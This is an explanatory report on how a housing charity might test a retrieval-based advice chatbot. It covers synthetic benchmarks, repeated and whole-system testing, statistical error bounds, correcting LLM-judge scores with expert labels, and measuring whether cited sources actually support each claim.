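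In one of the Open Data Institute's examples of such failures, Llama 3.1 8B generated the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead a parent to spend money and worry unnecessarily. In another, GPT-OSS-20B gave false conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died.

These results are useful for shortlisting models, but they cannot replace the charity's own test. The models answered from what they had learned in training, whereas the charity's system answers from retrieved passages, so its old section 21 leaflet would not affect a benchmark score. The mix of questions also differs, because the benchmark has nine pairs for every page and so gives an obscure page as much weight as one that thousands of people read each day. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that changes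 to the website make the benchmark outdated almost immediately, and they plan regular updates.

Synthetic questions, which are written by a model, tend to be stiff and full of keywords. Real ones are often chatty, long or ambiguous, such as a tenant's "got a letter, is it legal?", which doesn't say what the letter is. Majithia and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by basing the style on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. But each synthetic question still starts from a page that answers it, so the set contains few of the questions that are hard for real services to answer, such as those that need three pages, rest on a false belief or have no answer on the site.

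The instructions for writing the expected answers also discouraged unnecessary referrals to other authorities. This makes scoring easier, but a referral may be the most important part of the answer for a tenant with a court hearing the next day.

The charity can still use synthetic questions to fill gaps, for instance by generating 50 rewordings of a rare question. An adviser should check them, and the charity should report their results separately from those for real questions.

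### Asking the same question more than once

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, even at settings meant to prevent this. If the system gives a dangerous answer to a question on one attempt in ten, asking it once has a 10% chance of revealing the fault, and asking it ten times has about a 65% chance. Asking many questions once each still gives a fair estimate of the average error rate, so the charity can repeat only its most serious questions.

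Repeating the test over weeks, rather than on a single day, captures changes in the model and in the world as well as random variation. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a study in which researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models during the campaign and gathered over 16 million responses. The answers shifted markedly when companies updated the models and when campaign events occurred.

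Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a much smaller test in which people examined the answers more closely. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, or up to 1,540 answers from each. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

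Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, though, the answers were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. A one-day test could easily have missed these failures.

Outdated information was a more common weakness. Chatbots sometimes presented it as current, or did not recognise that a policy or figure had changed. The right answer can also change during a long test. If the charity had asked about section 21 every day in April and May 2026, it would have had to change its reference answer on 1 May. Each reference answer therefore needs a date, and someone has to update it when the law changes.

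Full Fact also found that where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented the rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute found a similar error when Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland.

Repetition alone will not expose this kind of mistake, because a chatbot can give a tenant in Cardiff the same English rules every day for ten weeks. The charity advises only on England, so it needs test questions from people in the other UK nations, including some who mention only a town.

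Full Fact's benchmark also leaves most subjects untested because it has only 22 questions. Asking them repeatedly gives good evidence of how answers change over time, but only weak evidence of any chatbot's overall error rate.

### Testing the complete system

The answer a tenant receives depends on the model and on the charity's instructions, document collection, search settings, filters and chat window. Even a small change to the instructions can matter. When Majithia and colleagues added three example answers to the prompt, the average score rose for five of the 11 models and fell for six. Kimi K2 rose from 0.75 to 0.80, while GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.80 to 0.75.

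The voting-information test before the US midterm elections of November 2026 showed that the choice of AI service also matters. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit founded by Gardner, commissioned the test. By late October its researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search features. The questions covered candidates in 63 close races and the rules for voting.

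In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

A score can also depend on how the test sends questions to the model. Many suppliers offer both a public chat product and a developer interface, which lets software send questions directly to the model. The chat product may add instructions, search tools and filters that the developer interface lacks, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

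An organisation that has to test through the developer interface can also put a sample of the same questions through the interface people use, on the same days. It should compare the answers one by one, because the two interfaces can have similar total scores but differ on individual questions.

The charity can avoid this problem by sending its test questions through the same chat window that tenants use, with the same documents and filters. It should also record the version of every part, because suppliers change their products without asking. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, a study of voter questions by a US nonprofit, found that Google AI's output changed during the research, and more for election questions than for other topics. The researchers also put questions to Google AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of visiting sites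 sceptical of elections, because a product that personalises its answers may give them different answers.

Some faults appear only when people use the finished product. The developers of the impact-assessment chatbot watched colleagues try it on recorded video calls, then ran a month-long trial with a larger group. The developers found that some users did not notice the tabs containing the sources, some links did not open, and the system sometimes shared one user's session with another. Scoring answers for quality would not have revealed the session fault, which on a housing charity's website could show a tenant's messages to a stranger.

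## What a test result proves about the error rate

Suppose the charity draws 300 questions at random from its logs and puts them through the chat window, and its advisers find no serious errors in the answers. A system that makes one serious error in every 300 answers on average would still have a 37% chance of producing this result. Before they release the system, the trustees need to know how high its error rate could be given such a result, which statisticians call a confidence bound.

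### What a clean test rules out

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 error-free answers is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at higher rates it is smaller. So an error-free test of 300 questions rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This confidence level means that if many testers used the same method, no more than one in 20 would get a bound below the true rate.

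Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the bound for any clean test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the test finds errors, the bound is the error rate at which a test would find that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time. The 3 becomes about 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two.

The table shows how many randomly drawn questions a test needs to support each of the charity's required levels, depending on how many errors of the relevant class the advisers find.

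| Severity | Required level | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 0.025% | 12,000 | 19,000 | 25,200 |
| Moderate | 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| Minor | 2% | 150 | 240 | 310 |

The charity can manage the tests in the lower two rows, but not the one in the top row, which comes from the trustees' limit of two serious errors in 8,000 answers. If an adviser needs 20 minutes to write each reference answer, the 12,000 needed for that test would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. Even then, a system that made serious errors at half the permitted rate would have only a 22% chance of passing, which requires answering all 12,000 questions without a serious error.

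The advisers' risk labels partly solve this problem. Suppose they judge that only one question in ten could lead to serious harm if answered wrongly. The limit of two errors a month would then apply to 800 answers instead of 8,000, which is an error rate of 0.25%, and a test of 1,200 such questions with no errors would support that rate. But this relies on the labels being right. One unnoticed serious error a month among the other 7,200 answers would already be half the limit, and ruling out even that rate would take more than 21,000 error-free questions. Testing alone therefore cannot establish the 0.025% level, so the trustees also need safeguards that do not depend on the system answering correctly, such as sending certain topics straight to advisers.

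Small sets of dangerous questions prove even less. If the system handles all 30 of the added questions about violent partners and landlords well, the upper bound on its error rate for such questions is 9.5%. At 20 such questions a month, it could still give almost two dangerous answers a month.

### A published rate of 1.8%

Shanivendra (2026), in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, tested a RAG system on 298 US federal and state tax documents, using 55 questions written by hand. The system has to cite a source in every paragraph and refuses to answer when its best passage matches the question too weakly. Shanivendra reports a hallucination rate of 1.8%, where a hallucination is a claim that appears without evidence, but gives no confidence interval.

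If the headline figure of 1.8% means that one query in 55 produced unsupported claims, the 95% upper bound is about 8.3%, so the result is compatible with unsupported claims in one answer out of 12. A tax office that requires a rate of 2% or lower could not release the system on this evidence, even though the headline figure meets that requirement.

The bound may be higher still, because a refusal cannot contain an unsupported tax claim and should not count towards the total. Shanivendra reports that the system correctly refused 88% of the time when the documents held no answer, which would fit 22 refusals in 25 queries. If so, it answered at most 33 of the 55 queries. One bad answer in 33 is an error rate of 3%, with an upper bound of nearly 14%.

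The usual textbook formula for error bars would have hidden much of this. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result. For one failure in 55, it gives a range of −1.7% to 5.3%, although an error rate can't be negative. For no failures, it gives a range of exactly zero, as if the test had proved the system perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend other methods for small tests, and consider the exact binomial interval, the two-sided version of the bound used here, wider than necessary. For a release decision, it is reasonable to err toward a wider interval.

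A bound also applies only to the kind of question in the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of that work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The trustees care about the wider population, and Shanivendra's 55 queries were one person's idea of what tax analysts ask, so even the 8.3% figure is weak evidence of the error rate on questions that taxpayers would type.

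### Why 3,000 answers can be worth 300

The rule of three assumes that the answers are independent. Repeated answers to the same question often are not, because the outdated leaflet or missed passage that caused one error can cause it again. Suppose the charity asks each of its 300 questions ten times and finds no errors in 3,000 answers. The bound would be 0.1% if all the answers were independent. If every question either always fails or never fails, the nine repeats of each question add no information and the bound stays at 1%.

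Repeating each question does help to average out a model's random variation, which can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, points out that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), answering each question four times halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

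Questions on the same subject also overlap. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Allowing for this tripled the standard error. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks 250 maths questions in several languages, this adjustment nearly doubled the standard error. The charity would have the same problem if it translated 100 questions into Polish and Bengali and counted them as 300 independent questions.

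A common approximation for the effective number of independent questions is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per cluster and r is how strongly results within a cluster are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 questions drawn from 100 guidance pages, ten to a page, and r at 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The test is then equivalent to about 270 independent questions, and finding no errors supports an upper bound of 1.1% on the error rate instead of 0.3%. Sampling by topic, as the charity did to find its weak spots, does not itself weaken the bound, provided the questions within each topic are independent and the charity weights the results by topic.

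Tuning is a different problem because it biases the score itself. Suppose developers try 20 versions of the instructions on the same 500 questions, and every version has a true error rate of 4%. Each should make about 20 errors, but some will make fewer by chance. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would typically be around 12 errors, or 2.4%. The upper bound for 12 errors in 500 is about 3.9%, which is below the true rate. The calculation assumes a single test, but the developers ran 20 and kept the best result.

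*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the highest score. In Messing's own simulation, picking the best of ten variants raised the expected score by 0.26 points on a 1-to-5 scale with no real improvement.

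Testing many measures at once makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose the charity tests five topics and launches whichever ones pass. If all five were just over their limits, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 23%. The charity can correct for this by allowing each topic a 1% chance of passing wrongly instead of 5%, but the rule of three then becomes a rule of 4.6, so each topic needs 460 questions instead of 300.

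An organization that launches only when all five topics pass does not need to correct for running five tests, because a single topic over its limit would still block the release at least 95% of the time. It should expect a good system to fail sometimes, since bad luck on any one of the five tests is enough to block the release.

### Freezing the system and testing once

To keep tuning from distorting the result, the charity fixes every part of the system and writes down the grading rules, the number of questions and the required levels before running the held-out test set. It runs that test only once. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow the same order for AI agents in *READY or Not*, freezing the chosen setup before testing it on cases they did not use to choose it.

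The number of questions has to be on that list. A team that checks the results after every 100 questions and stops as soon as the bound is low enough gets several chances to pass, much like the developers with 20 sets of instructions.

If the system fails, developers should look at the questions it got wrong. Those questions then become part of the development set, so the next release test needs new ones. A charity with 1,200 good questions might therefore keep half in reserve. This makes the first test weaker, since 600 answers without an error support an upper bound of 0.5% on the error rate, compared with 0.25% for all 1,200. Using the whole set in one test makes sense only if the team is fairly sure of passing.

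### When a language model does the grading

Limited expert time keeps these samples small, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. A judge can grade 10,000 answers overnight, but it also makes mistakes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

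Two advisers grade each answer in a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settle any disagreement. The charity then calculates the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails.

Suppose the judge passes 99% of good answers and fails 60% of bad ones. If 68 out of 1,000 answers are bad, its verdicts would look like this.

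| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 923 | 27 | 950 |
| Judge fails | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the advisers on 964 of the 1,000 answers, or 96%, but it misses 40% of the errors the charity is trying to count. When bad answers are rare, agreement mostly measures how a judge treats good ones. A judge that passed every answer would still agree with the advisers on 93%.

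Choosing a judge by agreement can therefore lead to the wrong one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy, 90% against 85%, although it misses far more violations. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, also depends on how common violations are.

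Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which the first judge scores 81% and the second 75%. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best in 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is more appropriate for ranking models than for a charity looking for dangerous advice.

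### Correcting the judge's score

The judge in the table reports that 95% of answers pass, when the true figure is about 93%. The charity can work back from one to the other. If p is the true share of good answers, the judge passes two groups: the good answers it recognises and the bad ones it misses. Its pass rate, q, is therefore

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

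p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the charity's numbers, this is (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.99 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.55 ÷ 0.59, which is 93.2%. The error rate is 6.8%, over a third higher than the 5% the judge reported.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If the advisers' sample contains 40 bad answers and the judge correctly fails 24 of them, its specificity is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 75%. Putting those two values into the formula gives error rates of 9.5% and 5.4%. Grading another 10,000 answers with the judge would not narrow that range, because experts have labelled too few bad answers.

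*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-labelled ones, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

They also ask whether using a judge is better than just averaging the experts' grades. On Chatbot Arena data, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The charity's judge fails the same test, because even with unlimited judged answers, its corrected score would have about 16% more variance than the average of the advisers' own grades.

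The judge is too inaccurate to measure the rate of serious errors. If two of 8,000 answers contained serious errors, it would wrongly fail nearly 80 good answers and probably miss one of the two bad ones. It could still pick out answers for advisers to read first.

### Combining many judged answers with a few expert labels

Prediction-powered inference gets more out of the same judge. It starts with the judge's pass rate on a large set of answers and adjusts it by the average gap between experts and judge on a small random sample:

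true pass rate ≈ judge's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of 10,000 answers. Advisers grade 500 more, drawn at random from the same questions. They reject 14 that the judge passed and accept four that it failed, so they pass ten fewer than the judge, a difference of two percentage points. Subtracting this from 95% gives an estimated pass rate of 93%.

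The margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, compared with 2.2 points if the charity used the 500 expert grades alone. Without the judge, it would need about 800 expert grades to get the same margin. The judge narrows the margin because its grades mostly agree with the advisers', so the difference between the two varies less than the advisers' grades do.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased even when the judge is biased, because the method uses the expert sample to measure the judge's bias and remove it. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts the judge's weight. If the judge is close to guessing, its weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the experts' average.

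All this depends on how the charity picks the answers for experts to grade. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes earlier results do not affect which answers are sampled. Staff would break that assumption if they sent experts whichever answers looked suspicious, though newer versions of the method can allow for this.

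A balanced sample causes a similar problem. Suppose the advisers grade 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure specificity better. The judge passes 99 of the good answers and 40 of the bad ones, or 69.5% of the sample, while the advisers pass 50%. Subtracting this 19.5-point gap from 95% gives 75.5%, which is far too low. The sensitivity and specificity formula still gives 93.2%. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula for this reason, but it assumes that the judge grades good and bad answers as accurately in the balanced sample as in real use. If staff wrote the bad answers themselves, the mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

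The assumption can also fail when the charity changes the model that writes the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of labels increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

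The judge's sensitivity and specificity on Gemma's answers added up to only 1.09, where 1 is no better than guessing. The formula divides by the sum minus 1, so a small error in either figure causes a very large error in the result. Fiedler advises evaluators to report both figures with intervals, and to make a weaker claim when the figures are poor instead of looking for a more favourable formula. The charity would need new expert labels for each new answering model, even if it kept the same judge.

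Ordinary error bars also leave out the error that comes from the choice of judge. Messing had three judges grade 141 responses for safety, using five wordings of the instructions, three randomness settings and eight repeats. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for about 4%. Intervals that left out these choices contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included them.

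Adding judges is a cheap way to reduce the standard error. In that safety test, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut it by 49% at nine times the cost, and all 50,760 gradings in the experiment cost only about $12. However, three judges can all miss the same error. If they all pass the answer that leaves out the exception for lodgers, only the advisers' labels will reveal the mistake.

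## Checking that a source supports every claim

An expert has to write a reference before anyone can mark an answer against it. Checking an answer against its own citations requires only the answer and the pages it links to, so the charity can also check live answers to questions that nobody anticipated.

The check has five steps: split the answer into claims, match each claim to its citation, confirm that the source opens, test whether the passage supports the claim, and judge whether the source is current and suitable.

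### The five steps

A claim has to make sense by itself before anyone can look for support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that has just named George Harrison's first solo album. A user asks how old he was when it came out, and the chatbot replies that he was 25. No page can support a sentence about an unnamed "he", so the checker has to expand the reply to say that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Similarly, if a tenant asks "How long do I get?" and the charity's system replies "Usually four months", the claim to check is that private landlords in England usually have to give four months' notice.

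A checker can split an answer too little or too much. "Your landlord must give a reason and pay your moving costs" contains two claims, and a checker who treats them as one may find the requirement to give a reason on the cited page and overlook the moving costs. "If you rent privately, you usually get four months" is a single claim, because without its condition it would be wrong for a lodger.

The charity requires a numbered citation marker in every factual sentence because markers make it easy to match claims to citations, which is impossible when the system only lists links under the answer. A claim without a citation counts as unsupported even if it is true.

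The link also has to open. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a large study of citations, found that 2.1% to 15.5% of the cited addresses were unreachable, depending on the model. One link led to the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, which would have been an excellent source, but the site had closed months earlier, so readers could not check the assessment.

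To test for support, Rashkin and colleagues ask whether a reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage and s is the claim. For example, the sentence "According to the government's overview, private landlords must give a legal reason" passes. The test allows some inference, including arithmetic, so a page with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the claim about his age. The result also depends on when someone asks the question, since a claim that the law changed "last month" soon becomes false.

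Finally, the checker assesses whether the source is reliable, because an old leaflet or a letting agent's advert may support the claim and still be a poor basis for advice.

### One answer, six claims

Suppose the charity's system gives the tenant an answer with six claims and five citations.

| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords have not been able to use section 21 since 1 May 2026 | Government overview | Yes |
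| The landlord must give a legal reason | Government overview | Yes |
| The landlord must always give four months' notice | Government overview | No, because some reasons allow less |
| Different rules apply to lodgers | Charity's page on deposits | No, because the page covers only deposits |
| The tenant can claim compensation | None | No |
| Some court cases that began before May can continue | Government overview | Yes |

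Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, here three out of six, or 50%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, here three out of five, or 60%. (The CitizenQuery benchmark uses the words "precision" and "recall" differently, to compare an answer with an expected answer instead of with its sources.)

The three failures need different repairs. The claim about notice needs the word "usually" instead of "always". The claim about lodgers is true and only needs a link to the overview. The system should not have made the claim about compensation.

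Developers can easily raise either measure without improving the other. If they removed the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 50%. If they attached both pages to every claim, the claim about lodgers would be supported and recall would rise to 67%, but precision would be 33% because only four of the 12 citations would support their claim.

Even together, the two measures give equal weight to trivial and important claims. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer to a question about how long a character in a novel spends in a coma. The answer has five citations for the book's title and the fact that it is a novel, but none for the three months in a coma. The charity should therefore report recall separately for claims that could cause serious harm if wrong.

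Rashkin and colleagues relied on trained people to apply their test. Gao, Yen and colleagues automated it in ALCE, a benchmark presented in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). A second model checks whether the cited passages together imply each sentence. On one set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. Those models are long out of date, but the two measures remain useful.

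ALCE counts sentences instead of claims, which can change the score. If the charity's system had put the legal reason and the notice period into one sentence, the whole sentence would have counted as unsupported because of the wrong word "always", and recall would have been two out of five, or 40%. ALCE's precision score also penalizes extra citations less than the attached-pages example suggests. If two passages each support a sentence, both count as good citations, because writers often cite more than one source for an important point.

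Gao and colleagues also found that a system can score almost perfectly on both measures by copying its top search result word for word and citing it. Such a system could send the tenant the old section 21 leaflet, so citation scores are useful only alongside a test of whether the answers are right.

### How small error rates add up

If each of an answer's six claims has a 5% chance of an unsupported citation, and the errors are independent, about 26% of answers contain at least one (1 − 0.95^6). That is about 2,100 of the charity's 8,000 answers a month. To bring the share of affected answers down to 5%, the charity would have to reduce the rate per claim to about 0.85%.

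Errors tend to cluster, because one missed passage can make several claims in the same answer wrong. In data from Seo and colleagues, 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed to reflect their source, and its responses averaged 12.7 citations. If errors were independent, about 83% of responses would contain at least one such failure, but only 62.9% did. Part of the gap also comes from variation in length, since responses with few citations have fewer chances to fail.

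The charity should therefore count affected answers directly instead of calculating them from the rate per claim. It should report both figures, because a 95% success rate per claim sounds much better than a fault in one in four answers.

### What 761,495 citations show

Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and gave them to ten models from five companies, all with web search. They downloaded the cited pages and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each citing sentence with its page. The resulting dataset, CiteTrace, contains 761,495 citations that GPT-4o-mini could assess.

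| Verdict | Meaning | Share of citations | Part of the 30.6% failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the main claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The claim is more certain or general than the page | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page concludes the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The claim comes from a different part or context of the page | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated | The page does not contain the claim | 24.5% | Yes |

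The headline figure of 30.6% for citations that distort their source leaves out amplified and contradicted citations, even though a page that contradicts a claim does not support it. The charity would fail an answer that turned "usually" into "always", so the better figure for its purposes is the 38.8% of citations that were not fully supported.

A claim classed as "fabricated" can still be true. In one of the study's examples, Grok correctly described the structure of an image-recognition system but linked to a tutorial that did not contain the details. In another, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 survived, and linked to a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Seo and colleagues class this as fabricated because the figure does not appear on the page. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply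 99.4% survival. The test proposed by Rashkin and colleagues allows arithmetic, so under that test the page supports the figure. How strict the judge is can therefore raise the failure rate as well as lower it.

Separately, 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable sources. The share was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for other subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a question about exercise after giving blood by closely following a fitness app's blog. The citation was accurate, but the blog was a poor source for medical advice.

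The study scored each page's suitability from its subject and type of publisher, using a table that specialists in each field had reviewed. The method is consistent but crude, because a haematologist's careful blog post would get the same low score as the fitness app's.

No model had low rates of both unsuitable sources and distorted citations, and models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations, but 42.3% of its citations distorted their source. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

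I doubt this trade-off is unavoidable. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest share of unsuitable sources, 33.5%, but used its sources with only average accuracy. Perplexity's reasoning model had almost the same share of unsuitable sources as the company's standard model but distorted its sources about half as often, 18.0% against 34.1%. Models from the same company had similar results, so the ten models are closer to five independent cases. Seo and colleagues suspect that each company's search system explains much of the pattern, but their data cannot separate the effect of search from the effect of writing.

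The study has other limits. It relied on a single LLM judge, which agreed well with human annotators on 200 examples per task but still makes errors that require correction. The researchers retrieved only 58.3% of the distinct pages the models cited. The missing pages were mostly on forums, blogs and social media, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher. It is unknown whether the models quoted the missing pages more or less accurately than the pages retrieved.

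The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many answers contain a bad citation. Its abstract gives the share of users who encounter at least one as up to 96%, while its introduction and discussion give up to 90%. The detailed results match the 96% figure, but they measure shares of responses, not users. They range from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, the worst of the ten models. A response also counts if its only fault is an unsuitable source, or one whose purpose does not fit the question, so 96% is not the share of answers with a false claim.

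### Citing a page without opening it

A web search returns links, each with a few lines of text called a snippet. A model can write its answer from the snippets and cite pages it never opened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied the consequences using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and drug label warnings.

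In one example, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. With its normal web search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the episodes.

The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten search results for each fact. Answers written from snippets alone gave the old value 6.4% of the time (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model cited a page it had opened. The cited page contradicted the answer in 6.4% of the snippet cases and 2.3% of the opened-page cases.

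These figures do not prove that opening the page prevents the error, because models may open pages more often for some questions than for others. Sports questions also account for much of the gap. Among the open models, 20.2% of sports answers from snippets were stale, compared with 2.1% of those citing an opened page, although the second figure is based on one stale answer in 48.

A further experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers asked the models about 50 athletes who had changed clubs, and put each athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B had endorsed the old club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, but in none when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3 8B, a weaker model, improved only from 16 errors in 49 cases to 8, so a model can still give an outdated answer when the prompt contains the right page.

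The charity's system puts retrieved passages straight into the prompt, so unopened web pages aren't a problem. But a short passage can have the same weakness as a snippet if the exception or the date is elsewhere in the document. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model the whole section around each short passage the system retrieves.

A citation check would also have caught many of the stale answers. Among models asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 stale answers, compared with 6 of 694 current ones. The check works here because most of the cited pages were up to date. It would not have caught the PayPal error, where the cited page was as out of date as the answer.

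### A source that supports an answer and a source that produced it

A page can support a claim even if the model did not use the page to write it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Germany. A model that learned the answer in training can write "Berlin", then look for a passage containing the word and cite it. The citation is correct if the passage names Berlin as the capital, but wrong if it only discusses the city's nightlife.

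Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced the statement. Citation precision and recall measure only whether the document supports the statement.

Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, so their citations cannot show where the answer came from. Gao and colleagues tested this design with ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. The answers were nearly as correct as those written from retrieved passages (38.3 against 40.4), but citation recall was much lower, at 26.7% against 73.6%. A charity that adds links to finished answers should expect many of the links not to support the claims they accompany.

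Systems that cite as they write can also cite documents they didn't use. Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for RAG, answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words from each answer into a different document and asked again. If the model cited that document for those words, it was probably matching text instead of using the evidence. The model did so in 12% of cases when the words were added to a random document, 57% when they were added to a relevant document it had not cited, and 55% when they were added to one it had cited for something else.

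The last of those figures is unreliable. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control in which they copied no words. When they chose documents that the model had already cited for something else, the model cited all of them again somewhere in its control answers. The citation rates of 79% to 90% they measured with the words added are therefore not evidence of text matching, at least when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer.

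The control rate was zero for relevant documents that the model had not cited, so the effect was real. The citation moved to the altered document in about 14% of cases on two sets of questions, 9% on another and 3% on the last. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

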